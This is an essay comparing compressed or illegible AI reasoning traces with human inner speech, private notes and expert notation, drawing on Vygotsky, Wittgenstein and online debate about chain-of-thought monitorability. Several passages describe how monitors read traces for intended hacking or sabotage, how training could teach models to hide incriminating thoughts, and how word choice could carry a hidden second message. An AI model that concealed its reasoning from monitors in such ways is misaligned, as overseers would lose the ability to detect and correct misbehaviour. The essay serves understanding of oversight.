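# Human inner speech and expert shorthand as analogies for compressed AI reasoning

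## What compressed AI reasoning looks like and why it is compared with human thought

Compressed AI reasoning is text in which an AI model works through a problem in abbreviated or idiosyncratic language. Many language models write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Most traces read like hurried but ordinary prose. Some are hard to follow, and researchers disagree about whether people will still be able to read traces as training intensifies. Both sides support their case by comparing traces with the words people use only for themselves, in inner speech (the experience of talking silently to oneself) and in the private notes of scientists and other experts.

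### The Fable 5 text

At the start of July 2026, a Reddit user called No-Head-Royal gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 two problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The fullest account is *Fable 5解题解到破防，一句“啊啊啊”刷屏了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 ("Machine Heart"). The first problem was so hard that the model hit its limit on reasoning length, so the user tried an easier one. Instead of a solution, the web page showed a long run of broken-off muttering, including "DATA DATA DATA. GO.", "GRRR", "GAAAH" and "PHEW". According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, users normally see only a summary of the model's reasoning, so many readers thought the screenshots showed the raw trace. One blogger wrote that the model seemed to have made up a private language. Another commenter, Nathan Calvin, compared the text to the diary of a brilliant PhD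 student who had not slept enough.

A second Chinese outlet, 爱范儿, went through the screenshots line by line in *太蠢，不配用Claude Fable 5？* (2026) and interpreted the outbursts as marking turns in the work. "GRRR" follows a remark that commitments made now alter earlier stretches of a path, which breaks the rule in use, and the next step counts the cost in advance instead. "GAAAH" comes where the text moves from theory to testing a simple program against a slow but reliable one. "PHEW" follows a limit that seems to hold, shortly before an apparent violation. This reconstruction is plausible, but it took a reader who knew some contest programming, and there is no known answer to check it against.

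Much about the incident remains unconfirmed, since the screenshots come from a single user and Anthropic had not commented on the post when 机器之心 published its account on 3 July. It is also unclear how raw reasoning could have reached a page that normally shows a summary. Several commenters objected to the word "leaked" because Anthropic had already described text of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, is a safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. It describes reasoning that is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, usually because it is telegraphic or full of jargon. On rare occasions, the reasoning is almost completely illegible.

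The worst example in the card comes from a playing-card puzzle near the end of training. In most episodes with long reasoning, the model began in plain language that gradually became incomprehensible. The printed excerpt is a dense mix of suit symbols, arrows, hyphens and skull emojis, with one German curse. Some of the notation is easy to decipher. Braces enclose a set of cards, an arrow means "move to" or "leads to", and a skull marks a dead end. A writer on the forum LessWrong, whose argument 机器之心 summarises, thinks the whole passage is heavily abbreviated English mixed with card notation. The model typically returned to normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

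The system card makes the Reddit screenshots believable, but neither source shows how common such text is in everyday use. Anthropic labelled its example extreme, and the Reddit user posted the text because it was odd. Other companies' models also produce hard-to-read reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) tested 14 models and found that three from Chinese developers (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their traces before answering coherently. Claude models' traces were notably easier to read at the time.

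### How a model comes to write this way

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one token, the model runs its input through a fixed stack of computing layers. It then adds the new token to the input and runs the stack again. Each run can do only a limited amount of computation, so a hard problem takes many runs, and the written text carries results from one to the next. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen compares this to a schoolchild writing an intermediate sum on scratch paper so as not to have to hold it in mind.

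Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the point more exactly in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the written tokens. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. It follows that the trace of a hard problem holds information the model uses, but not that a person can understand it. Their argument for readability is that models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and by default keep using words roughly as people do.

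Later training can weaken that habit. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and a checker evaluates only the final result. Training then makes all the text of the successful attempts more likely, including both sensible steps and unnecessary words. The reward does not depend on whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

Developers often add a length penalty because long traces cost money. Suppose an attempt earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.0001 points for each token. A correct attempt of 4,000 tokens then scores 0.6 and one of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8, so training favours the shorter one. The model may shorten its traces by using terser wording or by leaving out steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such a penalty for its V3.2 model, along with a reward for keeping to one language. In *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), the pseudonymous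 writer 1a3orn found that V3.2's traces start in nearly complete sentences and later lose verbs and even the spaces after commas. Chinese phrases occasionally appear in the English despite the language reward.

This matters because people use traces to monitor models. A monitor, usually another AI system, reads the trace and flags signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues give examples in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI reported that this kind of monitoring helped it catch misbehaviour while training a new model.

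A clearly written trace is not necessarily trustworthy, however. If training rewards a trace for looking good, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for exposing the traces of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. Redwood argues that this sharply lowers confidence that the traces would reveal an intent to misbehave.

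The word "neuralese" often comes up in these discussions. Hashim uses it for reasoning that a model does "in its head", in a form people cannot reliably understand. Others also apply it to strange written text, which people can at least examine.

### Compression, drift and non-functional text

A reasoning trace can be hard to read for different reasons. An invented thought can illustrate them: "The left shelf is full, so the red box has to go on the right shelf."

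Compression means saying the same thing in fewer words or tokens, as in "L full → red R." A reader who knows that the problem concerns boxes and shelves can still recover everything in the original. Abbreviating a word does not always save tokens, since a common word may be a single token while an unusual abbreviation takes two.

Drift is a gradual change in what words mean or how the writer uses them, whether or not the text gets shorter. The invented line might become "The left shelf is sleepy, so the red box has to go on the right shelf," where "sleepy" has come to mean "full". The sentence is still grammatical and as long as before, so a reader may not notice that it needs decoding.

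Non-functional text carries no content. Training reinforced it only because it happened to appear in successful attempts. Some authors call such words spandrels, after the evolutionary biology term for by-products of selection. For example, in "Left shelf full, lantern lantern willow, so red box right," a reader can skip "lantern lantern willow" without losing anything, provided the reader can tell that those words have no function.

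In practice the three mix, and researchers argue over particular cases, such as the odd recurring words in traces from OpenAI's o3 model. One partial test, based on a suggestion by Korbak and colleagues, is to alter a trace and see whether the final answer changes. Deleting idle words should make no difference. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence on its own, because the model may not have needed that part of the trace.

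This distinction affects the forecast because a length penalty encourages compression but gives no particular reason for words to change their meanings. Drift can happen without any pressure towards brevity if nothing keeps meanings fixed. One commenter on 1a3orn's essay expects both, and thinks drift is the harder problem for anyone trying to read the reasoning.

### What it takes to recover a message

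Whether a trace is "readable" depends on who is reading. "Recoverable" is a more useful term. A text is recoverable if someone other than the writer can reconstruct its meaning, given a stated amount of context, skill and time. A contest programmer with the problem statement and an hour to spare may be able to reconstruct the meaning of the Fable 5 fragments, while a casual reader with one screenshot may not.

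A writer can shorten a message by leaving out what the reader can infer. Someone who calls "Milk?" from the front door relies on the other person to know about the shopping trip and the empty fridge. A writer can also shorten a message by using a code that only the writer knows. Both methods produce short text, but the reader has the knowledge needed to understand it only in the first case.

For example, a gardener has eight pots, which hold basil, bay, chervil, chives, dill, mint, sage and thyme, and sends a friend a two-letter note about one of them. Before reading it, the friend thinks all eight equally likely. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. Each answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the options removes one bit, and it takes three halvings to get from eight options to one, so the friend starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. A note that cuts the equally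 likely options from *n* to *m* removes log₂(*n*/*m*) bits.

Suppose the note is "qx", from a list of codes that the gardener made up. If the friend has the list, one option remains and the note removes log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. Without it, all eight options remain and the note removes log₂(8/8) = 0 bits.

Now suppose the note is "ba", and the friend guesses that it starts a name. Basil and bay both fit, so the note removes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of uncertainty without a list. If the friend also knows that the plant is a shrub as tall as a person, that removes the last bit and leaves bay. The friend is using their own knowledge instead of the key.

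A reader without the key to a code can sometimes work it out. There are 40,320 ways to match eight codes with eight herbs, so the full key contains about 15.3 bits of information, five times as much as any one note. A friend who can compare the labels in the garden with the plants will have the full key after seven pots. With only a stack of notes, the friend may not be able to work it out unless the gardener mentions some herbs much more often than others, which is the kind of pattern codebreakers look for.

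Traces often come with context that helps a reader work out what the abbreviations mean. The reader usually has the problem and the final answer, and the early part of the trace may be in plain language. 1a3orn shows a DeepSeek trace that even lists its own abbreviations before using them. Gradual changes in an abbreviation's meaning are more likely to mislead. If "ba" had slowly come to mean mint, a reader would still confidently misread it as bay.

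Omitting content is different from compressing the wording. Anthropic advises developers to have Fable 5 keep its reports short by dropping details the reader does not need, not by squeezing the wording into fragments and arrow chains. To address the problem of private shorthand, Anthropic suggests telling the model, "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs."

### What people infer from the human cases

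Traces are easy to compare with human thought because the model writes them for its own later use. Hashim calls them "notes-to-self", and the same Anthropic instruction describes the terse text between a model's actions as thinking out loud. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), 1a3orn observed that people also have a private chain of thought in which they can hide their incoherence. On that view, a messy trace is like the private thinking that people seldom show.

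Some people infer from this that traces will drift away from language that others can read. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that speech for oneself leaves out whatever the thinker already knows, and a model that writes for no reader seems to be in a similar position. One commenter under 1a3orn's 2026 essay likewise compared traces from before safety training to phone notes written in a shorthand that had evolved over time and that probably nobody else could read.

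1a3orn draws nearly the opposite lesson from human practice. People who solve hard problems invent notation, as the founders of calculus did, but they add it to a language they already share with others, and none seem to have needed a whole new language. If models do the same, their traces will get denser, but a patient reader with the right background will still be able to understand them. The weakness of this argument is that a trace can technically be in English and still take more time to read than any overseer has.

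A third view is that the human cases prove little either way. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that people nearly always use language to communicate with others, which keeps even their jargon tied to what others understand. Outcome-based training puts no such pressure on a model's reasoning trace. If that pressure is what makes human notation recoverable, the hopeful comparison fails. The pessimistic comparison also has a weakness, because a person's private notes can rely on memories they never wrote down, whereas a model's reasoning on a long problem has to pass through the text, where a reader can at least look for it.

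## The view that private thought drifts away from shared language

People who expect reasoning traces to become unreadable can draw on a psychological theory from Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speech* (1934). In the seventh chapter, Vygotsky argued that inner speech has its own grammar and word meanings because, unlike speech to others, it doesn't have to supply what a listener doesn't know. Many psychologists of the time thought of inner speech as ordinary speech without the sound, in which case a recording of it would read like a transcript of someone talking.

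According to Vygotsky, the American behaviourist John B. Watson suspected that even a complete record of inner speech would be unintelligible to anyone who had not followed its development from full, social speech. Watson believed that habits develop short cuts, and that inner speech is a habit like any other. He could only imagine such a record, but an AI's reasoning trace is fairly close to one.

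### How speech for oneself changes

Vygotsky's best-known example is a group of people waiting for the "B" tram. When it appears, they say "It's coming", or just "B", rather than "The tram we have been waiting for is coming". Everyone at the stop knows the subject, so the speaker gives only the predicate. Vygotsky uses "predicate" in a psychological sense, to mean whatever is new to the listener, even if it is a noun or a single letter. Leaving out the subject works in conversation only when both people have the same thing in mind, but it always works in inner speech because thinkers know what they are thinking about. The subject stays in the mind like the digit a pupil carries in a sum, and Vygotsky concluded that inner speech consists entirely of predicates.

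Words themselves also shrink. In Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, Levin chalks thirteen initial letters for Kitty, who correctly reads them as "When you answered me, 'It cannot be,' did that mean never or then?" She replies with six letters, which he also understands. Tolstoy had declared his love to his future wife in this way. Vygotsky thought that people using inner speech are always in Levin and Kitty's position, since they know each word before they finish it. He cites a 1905 study by Lemaître in which twelve-year-olds thought of the sentence "Les montagnes de la Suisse sont belles" ("The mountains of Switzerland are beautiful") as a string of letters, with a vague outline of hills behind it. He did not claim that inner speech always reduces words to initials. The method fails once in the novel, when Levin cannot work out what Kitty has written and reads the answer in her eyes.

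Inner speech also changes what words convey. Vygotsky borrowed a distinction from the French writer Frédéric Paulhan between a word's meaning, roughly its stable dictionary definition, and its sense, everything the word brings to mind in a particular context. Krylov's fable of the dragonfly and the ant ends with the word "dance", which keeps its usual meaning but in the story conveys both "be merry" and "die". Gogol's title *Dead Souls* at first refers to dead serfs who remain on the official lists, so that landowners can still trade them. By the end it also covers the living characters, who are spiritually dead. Vygotsky argued that in conversation people usually start from a word's meaning and move outwards to its sense. In inner speech the sense dominates, and one word can absorb as much context as Gogol's title.

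Words can also fuse. Vygotsky's example is a verb in Delaware, a Native American language, made from the words for "obtain", "boat" and "us". Speakers used it to challenge an enemy to cross a river. The parts of such compounds often lose sounds when they join, and the result behaves as a single word. Vygotsky reports that children form more such compounds as their private speech comes closer to inner speech, but he gives no example from a child.

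Finally, words acquire private meanings. People who live closely together often develop a jargon that outsiders cannot follow, as the Irtenev brothers do in Tolstoy's *Childhood, Adolescence, and Youth*. Vygotsky thought that the same thing happens within one person. As the thinker uses a word, it picks up new shades of meaning, which in time become a new meaning. He compared this to Dostoevsky's scene in which six drunken workmen hold an entire argument using one unprintable noun, expressing scorn, doubt or delight through tone of voice. Vygotsky claimed that in inner speech one word can always express a whole chain of reasoning.

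### Why inner speech has to be rebuilt for others

Some of these changes are harder for an outsider to follow than others. Anyone who can see the tram stop can supply the missing subject. Initials are harder because the reader must guess what the writer was likely to say. A private idiom is harder still, since its meaning comes from the history of its use, and an outsider may not notice that the word's meaning has changed.

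Vygotsky called the meanings of inner speech untranslatable because an inner word stands for a whole situation as the thinker understands it, and no single word in the public vocabulary matches that. But he thought the thinker could still express the meaning by expanding the inner word into "a whole panorama of words", just as it takes the whole of Gogol's book to explain what its title has come to mean.

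To express inner speech to others, a speaker therefore has to restructure it by restoring the missing subjects, replacing private words with public ones and building full sentences. The speaker also has to divide up the thought. In Vygotsky's example, someone who sees a barefoot boy in a blue shirt running down the street grasps all this at once, but has to describe the boy, the shirt, the bare feet and the running one after another.

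The speaker can do this rebuilding because they still have the situation in mind. An outsider who has only the condensed words lacks most of that context. If the theory is right, much of the meaning of private speech lies outside the words, so even close study of the words alone may not recover it.

### The evidence from children

Nobody can record inner speech, so Vygotsky studied private speech, the talk that young children address to themselves aloud. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had observed that it declines and disappears around school age. Piaget saw it as a sign that young children have not yet learned to adapt their thinking to other people, and thought that it dies out as they become more social. If so, what remains of it should become easier to understand as children get older.

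Vygotsky reports that at three, children's private speech is almost the same as their speech to others. The differences then grow and are greatest at seven, just before children stop talking to themselves aloud. He compares this last change to a child who stops counting on their fingers and counts in their head instead. He also found that children talk to themselves more when a task becomes difficult, and that this talk is most condensed when they are using it to solve a problem. The second finding fits the comparison with AI models, whose reasoning traces are also attempts to solve problems.

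To test the two theories against each other, Vygotsky changed the child's audience. Piaget's theory implied that private speech should increase when a child has less need to adapt to other people. Vygotsky expected it to decrease, because he thought young children have not yet fully separated speech for themselves from speech for others. In each of three series of experiments, he measured a child's private speech in ordinary company and then changed one feature of the setting.

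| What the child lost | How the setting changed | Fall in private speech |
|---|---|---|
| The impression of being understood | The other children were deaf or spoke a different language | To zero in most cases, and about eightfold on average in the rest |
| Familiar company | The child was among strangers, at a separate table in a corner, or alone | About sixfold |
| The chance of being heard | The child was far from others in a large hall, an orchestra or other noise drowned out speech, or the child had to whisper | About 5.4-fold |

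Private speech fell in all three series, as Vygotsky had predicted, but his report is very thin by present standards. He does not report how many children took part, their exact ages, their individual results or how much those results varied. The ordinary setting always came first, so some of the fall could reflect tiredness or the strangeness of the new arrangement. His measure was Piaget's coefficient, roughly the share of a child's talk that is private, which is hard to interpret when the child has nobody else to talk to.

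The experiments also measured how much children talked to themselves, not how condensed or strange that talk became. They support the idea that private speech grows out of social speech. The idea that it moves away from shared language depends on Vygotsky's comparison between ages three and seven. He says only that the distinctive features rise from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent, without explaining how he counted them. His description of adult inner speech is even less certain, because he extrapolated it from the trend in children. Later psychologists have tried to measure directly how condensed inner speech is.

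One result fits poorly with how people now use the theory. Children who lost their audience mostly stopped talking to themselves, and Vygotsky does not report that their speech became harder to understand. A language model cannot stop producing text in this way on a hard problem, because it has to work through the problem in text.

### A text without a listener

Vygotsky's general rule was that when speech takes on a new function, its structure changes to suit. A language model trained only on human writing works through problems in language made for communication, as a three-year-old does. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then gives the model's text a new function, helping to produce a correct answer. If the comparison holds, the text should gradually develop its own structure.

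One objection is that traces are written, and Vygotsky regarded writing as the most fully expanded form of language, at the opposite extreme from inner speech. His reason was that an absent reader cannot see the writer's situation or hear a tone of voice, so everything has to be in the words. A trace is written but does not have to meet the needs of an absent reader, and on his theory its function should matter more than its form.

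In January 2026, Andresen reached a similar conclusion from the history of English. King Alfred finished translating a work by the Roman philosopher Boethius into Old English in 891. Few modern English speakers could read a sentence of it, although every generation since then has understood its parents and its children. Andresen says the language changed because people save effort, as when "going to" becomes "gonna", and because they need words for new concerns. The Old English word *gesælig* meant something like "blessed", then came to mean "innocent", then "pitiable", and eventually became "silly".

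Listeners slow these changes, because speakers cannot keep a shortcut that nobody understands. Sometimes listeners also force a repair. Old English nouns had endings that showed who was doing what to whom, so word order was fairly free. As people slurred the endings away, "the dog bit the man" could have become ambiguous, and English settled on a fixed word order that conveyed the same information. Andresen points out that a reasoning trace has no such listener. English took a thousand years to become unrecognisable even though its speakers had to understand one another, and training can change a model far more quickly.

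Without a listener, language can change, but something else has to cause the change. Andresen thinks the cause is efficiency, since ordinary English uses tokens on redundancy. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that this explains the strangest traces, because a model that was saving tokens would hardly repeat a word, as OpenAI's o3 did in phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter suggests that o3's style wandered because nothing rewarded it for staying close to human writing. In reply, a second commenter, who appears to be 1a3orn, argues that developers have good reason to remove habits that waste tokens. This commenter accepts that language could instead drift into a form no better or worse than English, and that the essay had not argued against this, but thinks it unlikely.

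The concern extends beyond online forums. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), who works at OpenAI, listed drift away from legible English as one of four developments that could stop people from monitoring models through their traces.

A trace also has a reader of sorts, because the model has to use what it wrote earlier. If a word in the trace contributes to the reasoning, its meaning must be stable enough for the model to continue from it. This limits how far the language can shift, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else can understand the text. Levin and Kitty similarly had to understand each other's chalk letters, but that wouldn't have helped a stranger read them.

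### Phone notes and isolated languages

Bronson Schoen is one of the few outsiders who have seen much raw reasoning from the leading models. He works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might covertly pursue their own goals. Discussing some of this reasoning in an August 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he said that the traces reminded him of "notes on my iPhone", a shorthand that its writer can still somewhat understand later. He almost certainly also wrote the comment about phone notes under 1a3orn's essay, which describes the shorthand as probably "unreadable to anyone else", though not a new alien language.

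The two versions describe different readers. "Milk, J, before 5" might remind its writer to buy milk for Jo before the shop closes. Someone else who found the phone would understand "milk" but have to guess the rest. Schoen's comparison fits Vygotsky's account well because in both, the private text relies on knowledge that is not on the page.

Schoen's explanation is also a version of the missing-listener argument. He thinks that models have a lot of slack in their reasoning, develop shorthand for some of the things they deal with, and face no pressure to return to standard English. This explanation does not require penalties for length. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had wondered whether such penalties were forcing the traces to be brief, but the same traces often copy out the whole question word for word, which would be odd if the model were under severe pressure to save tokens.

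He gave several examples of meanings that seem to shift. Early in training, "watchers" might refer to something inside a task that checks the answer, but later it more often refers to someone outside the task who judges the model. Recent models also use "train", "evaluation" and "benchmark" almost interchangeably. Schoen and his colleagues first hoped to compile a dictionary of the odd terms, but found that their meanings depended too heavily on context. This dependence on context is close to what Vygotsky meant by the dominance of sense over meaning.

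The resemblance may be partly superficial. Schoen roughly estimates that the strange words make good sense about a third of the time. Labenz objected that a writer who used "illusions" for many different things would end up confused, and that rare words with precise meanings would make a better shorthand. Schoen replied that the repeated words are probably much closer to noise than to an elaborate code, although he thinks they carry some signal. If he is right, many of them serve no function, and Vygotsky's theory does not apply to those, because the condensed words he described are full of meaning. "Watchers" is a better example of drift, since it does appear to refer to something, and what it refers to changes.

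The ambiguity makes it harder to use traces as evidence of misbehaviour. When Schoen and his colleagues prepared an earlier paper with OpenAI, the most time-consuming step was probably checking that each trace they presented as misbehaviour had no innocent explanation. Even a mostly readable trace can fail as evidence if the uncertain words come at the point where the model decides what to do.

A longer comment under *The unintelligibility is ours*, apparently also by Schoen, gives personal notes and geographically isolated languages as reasons to expect meanings to drift. It describes them as much weaker support than the evidence from models themselves, such as the growing use of odd words during o3's training.

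That caution seems right. Isolated speakers still share a language with one another, though the speech of outsiders may change in a different direction. For models, the isolated group would be a model and its successors, and human readers would be the outsiders. Such a group could form if developers train new models on the traces of older ones. One commenter in the thread suspects that OpenAI did this with o3 and that later models inherited its odd vocabulary.

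Andresen instead draws a comparison with Llanito, the mixture of Spanish and English that people speak in Gibraltar, which is convenient for those who know it and puzzling to everyone else. One example is "Llévate el brolly que it's raining cats and dogs." A person who knows both languages can soon work out that this is advice to take an umbrella, so the example does little to show that outsiders can never understand such speech. Andresen does not claim that they can't. In a passage reproduced in Language Hat's *On Thinkish*, he says that a reader could in principle still parse the strange traces with enough effort.

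How much effort that takes may depend on when the reader starts. Each generation of English speakers coped with small changes, but Alfred's English is foreign to someone who skips the centuries in between. Watson likewise made an exception for a listener who had followed inner speech from the beginning. A developer that keeps traces from every stage of training can look back at how "watchers" acquired its later use. A reader who sees only the finished model's traces has to work out that use from context, and may not realise the word has changed.

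## The view that compressed reasoning stays readable with effort

The shift in "watchers" affects one word in traces that are otherwise mostly English. 1a3orn's 2026 essay and the long exchanges in its comments make the fullest case that traces will remain recoverable despite such changes. 1a3orn does not claim that models naturally write clear, conventional English, so the position is narrower than some critics suggest. 1a3orn endorsed another commenter's summary, according to which there is little evidence about what makes traces easier or harder to read, and the pressure to solve problems probably doesn't determine their readability at current levels of ability. Much may depend on the details of training, including the kind of text a model starts from.

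In the essay, 1a3orn argues against the forecast that models will slide into a new and more efficient language as they take on harder problems. 1a3orn asks readers to imagine having a problem and to consider when inventing a language would be the best way to solve it.

### Notation and new languages

1a3orn answers that people add notation, as they did for calculus, and describes this notation as a small appendix to an existing language. A reader who doesn't know a symbol can often find its definition in the surrounding prose, and can read the rest of the page in the meantime.

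Lojban, by contrast, was designed to be less ambiguous than natural languages, which sounds useful for science, yet it has not featured in important discoveries. This is weak evidence, because hardly any scientists speak Lojban, so it has had few chances to help. The comparison is also imperfect, because Lojban was meant to reduce ambiguity, whereas a length penalty rewards brevity.

One commenter offered better counterexamples to the idea that nobody solves problems in a new language. People have invented mathematical, logical and programming languages and used them successfully, including on problems that have nothing to do with communication. A programming language is more than an appendix to English, since it has its own grammar and someone who reads only English cannot follow a long program. But its designers publish the rules, so other people can learn them. These examples give little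 reason to expect a model to write down its rules too, because outcome-based training does not reward it for doing so.

A second commenter doubted that human jargon differs sharply from a model's odd use of tokens. Both can arise through drift or because they are useful, and both may be too limited to describe everything, so their users have to mix them with a larger language. The big difference, in this commenter's view, is that people have an audience, so a mathematician whose notation baffles everyone will struggle to get a proof accepted.

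This reply seriously weakens the calculus example, because it attributes the readability of human notation to an audience, which the model lacks. But it does not show how far a model's language would drift without one. 1a3orn would not be surprised if models gave some words slightly more formal meanings, such as "watchers" for the grader, but says bored nine-year-olds could invent more of a new language in five minutes. The commenter who appears to be Schoen objects that nobody was predicting a language invented from nothing. The dispute was about whether meanings drift unless developers intervene, and this commenter thinks "slightly more formal" does not describe what happened to o3's vocabulary.

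The two sides are partly using different standards for readability. A trace can be far from a new language and still contain a crucial word that a monitor misunderstands.

### How much English can hold

1a3orn also argues that English can convey much more per word than it usually does. A good essay by George Orwell, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot or the pseudonymous writer Gwern is much denser than the average text by a person or a model, and people can still read it. A model under pressure to be brief can therefore shorten its reasoning a lot before it needs anything other than English. 1a3orn expects traces to become denser as models improve, which fits Anthropic's description of Fable 5's reasoning.

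A similar question came up in the comments on 1a3orn's 2025 post about strange traces. One commenter pointed out that a model can call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. If all eight words are equally likely, the choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a long trace contains many such choices. Ordinary-looking text could therefore carry a second message that readers would never notice.

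1a3orn replied that these words already differ in meaning. A plan can be reasonable without being robust, and a model that has to record the difference can use the right word. A separate code would duplicate or override distinctions that English already provides. 1a3orn added that reinforcement learning seems mostly to strengthen patterns a model already has, and that researchers have found it hard to teach models to reason in hidden codes.

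The comparison with Orwell has a problem, however, because published essayists write for strangers and include what a stranger needs. Someone making notes can fit just as many ideas into each line by leaving out things that only they know. One commenter on the 2026 essay argued similarly that very dense notes to oneself can diverge from explanations for others while remaining more or less English. The writer might in principle be able to explain them, but that does little to help a reader who has only the notes.

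Even when a reader can recover everything, doing so may take too long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 80 minutes to read a 20,000-word trace in plain English. If dense notation slows the reader down tenfold, a trace of the same length takes more than 13 hours. A developer could give the job to an AI monitor, but someone would then have to check that the monitor was decoding the text correctly.

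Vygotsky's theory is usually used to support the opposite forecast, but it also gives some support to the view that compressed reasoning can stay readable. He illustrates the changes he finds in inner speech with examples from conversation, such as the one-letter remark at the tram stop. Similarly, nobody answers "Do you want a glass of tea?" with "No, I do not want a glass of tea." In *Anna Karenina*, Levin's dying brother says something that only Kitty understands, because she has been following his thoughts closely to know what he needs. If people can decode condensed speech in conversation, a reader with enough context may be able to decode a compressed reasoning trace.

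Full sentences don't guarantee understanding either. Vygotsky quotes a comic verse in which a deaf man complains to a deaf judge that another man has stolen his cow. The other man, also deaf, replies that the meadow used to belong to his father, and the judge blames a girl. All three speak in complete sentences, but each is talking about a different subject. A reader who has followed a trace from the original problem is in something like Kitty's position, but one who has guessed the wrong subject may misread the trace as the judge misreads the case.

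Vygotsky's concession is limited. People always know what they are thinking about, so someone writing privately can abbreviate at points where no listener could follow.

### Thoughts that make sense only to the thinker

In the same reply about hidden codes, 1a3orn reported thinking almost entirely in terms that make sense to others, even though a person could build a very dense private language from the associations in their own head. 1a3orn finds that private terms are usually a sign of unclear and likely wrong thinking. If the same were true of models, training them to give correct answers would tend to remove private language, since confused reasoning fails more often.

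But a thought can be clear and still be wrong, like "Seven eights are fifty-four." And "L full → red R" may be correct even though it means nothing to someone who has never heard of the boxes and shelves.

When people explain an idea, they have to fill in missing steps, and someone who cannot explain a private term often discovers that it never meant anything definite. This is a reason to distrust terms that their users cannot explain, but it gives little reason to distrust shorthand that a writer could expand but has not needed to.

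Private words can also be useful without expressing a thought. Adele Lopez, a commenter on 1a3orn's post, described chanting "math math math" in her head when trying to think about mathematics, which seems to put her in the right frame of mind. Someone who overheard the chant would learn little from it, but it can't be wrong, because it isn't a claim.

Strange wording is even weaker evidence of confused reasoning in a model than in a person. A person's private terms can go wrong for years if nobody challenges them, whereas the odd words in a model's traces have survived a training process that checks the answers. 1a3orn presented this point as a heuristic and said that evidence would decide the matter.

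### Wittgenstein's diary

A stronger claim is that a language only one speaker could understand is impossible. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein defended this claim in *Philosophical Investigations*, beginning at section 243. He imagined a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate private sensations, which only the speaker can know, so nobody else can understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, he concluded that the speaker could not understand it either, because the speaker would have no way to give its signs a meaning.

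In section 258 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a diarist records a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on each day it occurs. The diarist cannot define "S" in words, because other people could then understand it, and can only concentrate on the sensation while writing the sign. When the diarist later writes "S" again, the question is what it means this time.

If "S" means whatever the diarist is feeling now, the entry cannot be wrong, because the same feeling supplies both the sign's meaning and the evidence that it applies. Wittgenstein concluded that the entry can't be called correct either, since "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct".

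The other answer is that "S" means the sensation the diarist named earlier. This works only if the first entry gave the sign a meaning, and the diarist's only evidence for that is a present impression that it did. Wittgenstein compared relying on such an impression to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports were true.

Looking inwards and making a mark is not enough to create a rule for using the mark. Many philosophers have read this as an argument about unreliable memory, and have objected that speakers of ordinary languages depend on memory too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that reading. Memory can be fallible, but there must be something definite for it to get right or wrong.

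Every interpretation of the argument is controversial, and some philosophers think it fails. In *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, Garrett concludes that the reasoning of section 258 is not cogent, and he argues that languages that happen to be private but need not be further support this conclusion.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out secret codes, because another person could in principle decipher the code someone uses to record their experiences, however obscure it is. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the argument also does not rule out a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth and invents a language for his own use. Crusoe lives in a world that exists independently of his impressions, so he can attach signs to things in it and later use those signs rightly or wrongly. Other interpreters think language requires an actual community.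 One way to reconcile the two views is to compare language to chess, which is essentially a game for two players, although one person can play it alone.

A reasoning trace is closer to Crusoe's language than to the diary. Wittgenstein's manometer example helps to explain why. Suppose the diarist measures their blood pressure with a manometer and finds that it rises whenever they have the sensation they call "S". "S" now has a public use, since it could simply mean that the diarist's blood pressure is rising. Whether the inner feeling was really the same each time no longer matters. Similarly, if a strange word in a trace helps a model reach answers that pass a check, people can study when the word appears and what follows from it.

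If Wittgenstein was right, others can in principle discover the meaning of any word that contributes to a model's reasoning, but doing so could be arbitrarily difficult. A code that would take a team of cryptographers ten years to break is still public by his standard. Traces that take too long to decode would be enough to defeat monitoring, so his argument does not resolve most of the concern among researchers who worry about it.

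### Quine's bushes

Another reply to 1a3orn is that inventing a language is hard work for people but not for models. Training constantly adjusts a model's internal representation of every token as a side effect of whatever else the model is learning, so in that sense the model is always making up new languages. The commenter thinks these usually resemble human language because most training tasks reward text that sounds human. 1a3orn answered that every thought a person has also slightly changes their inner language, and cited an image from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

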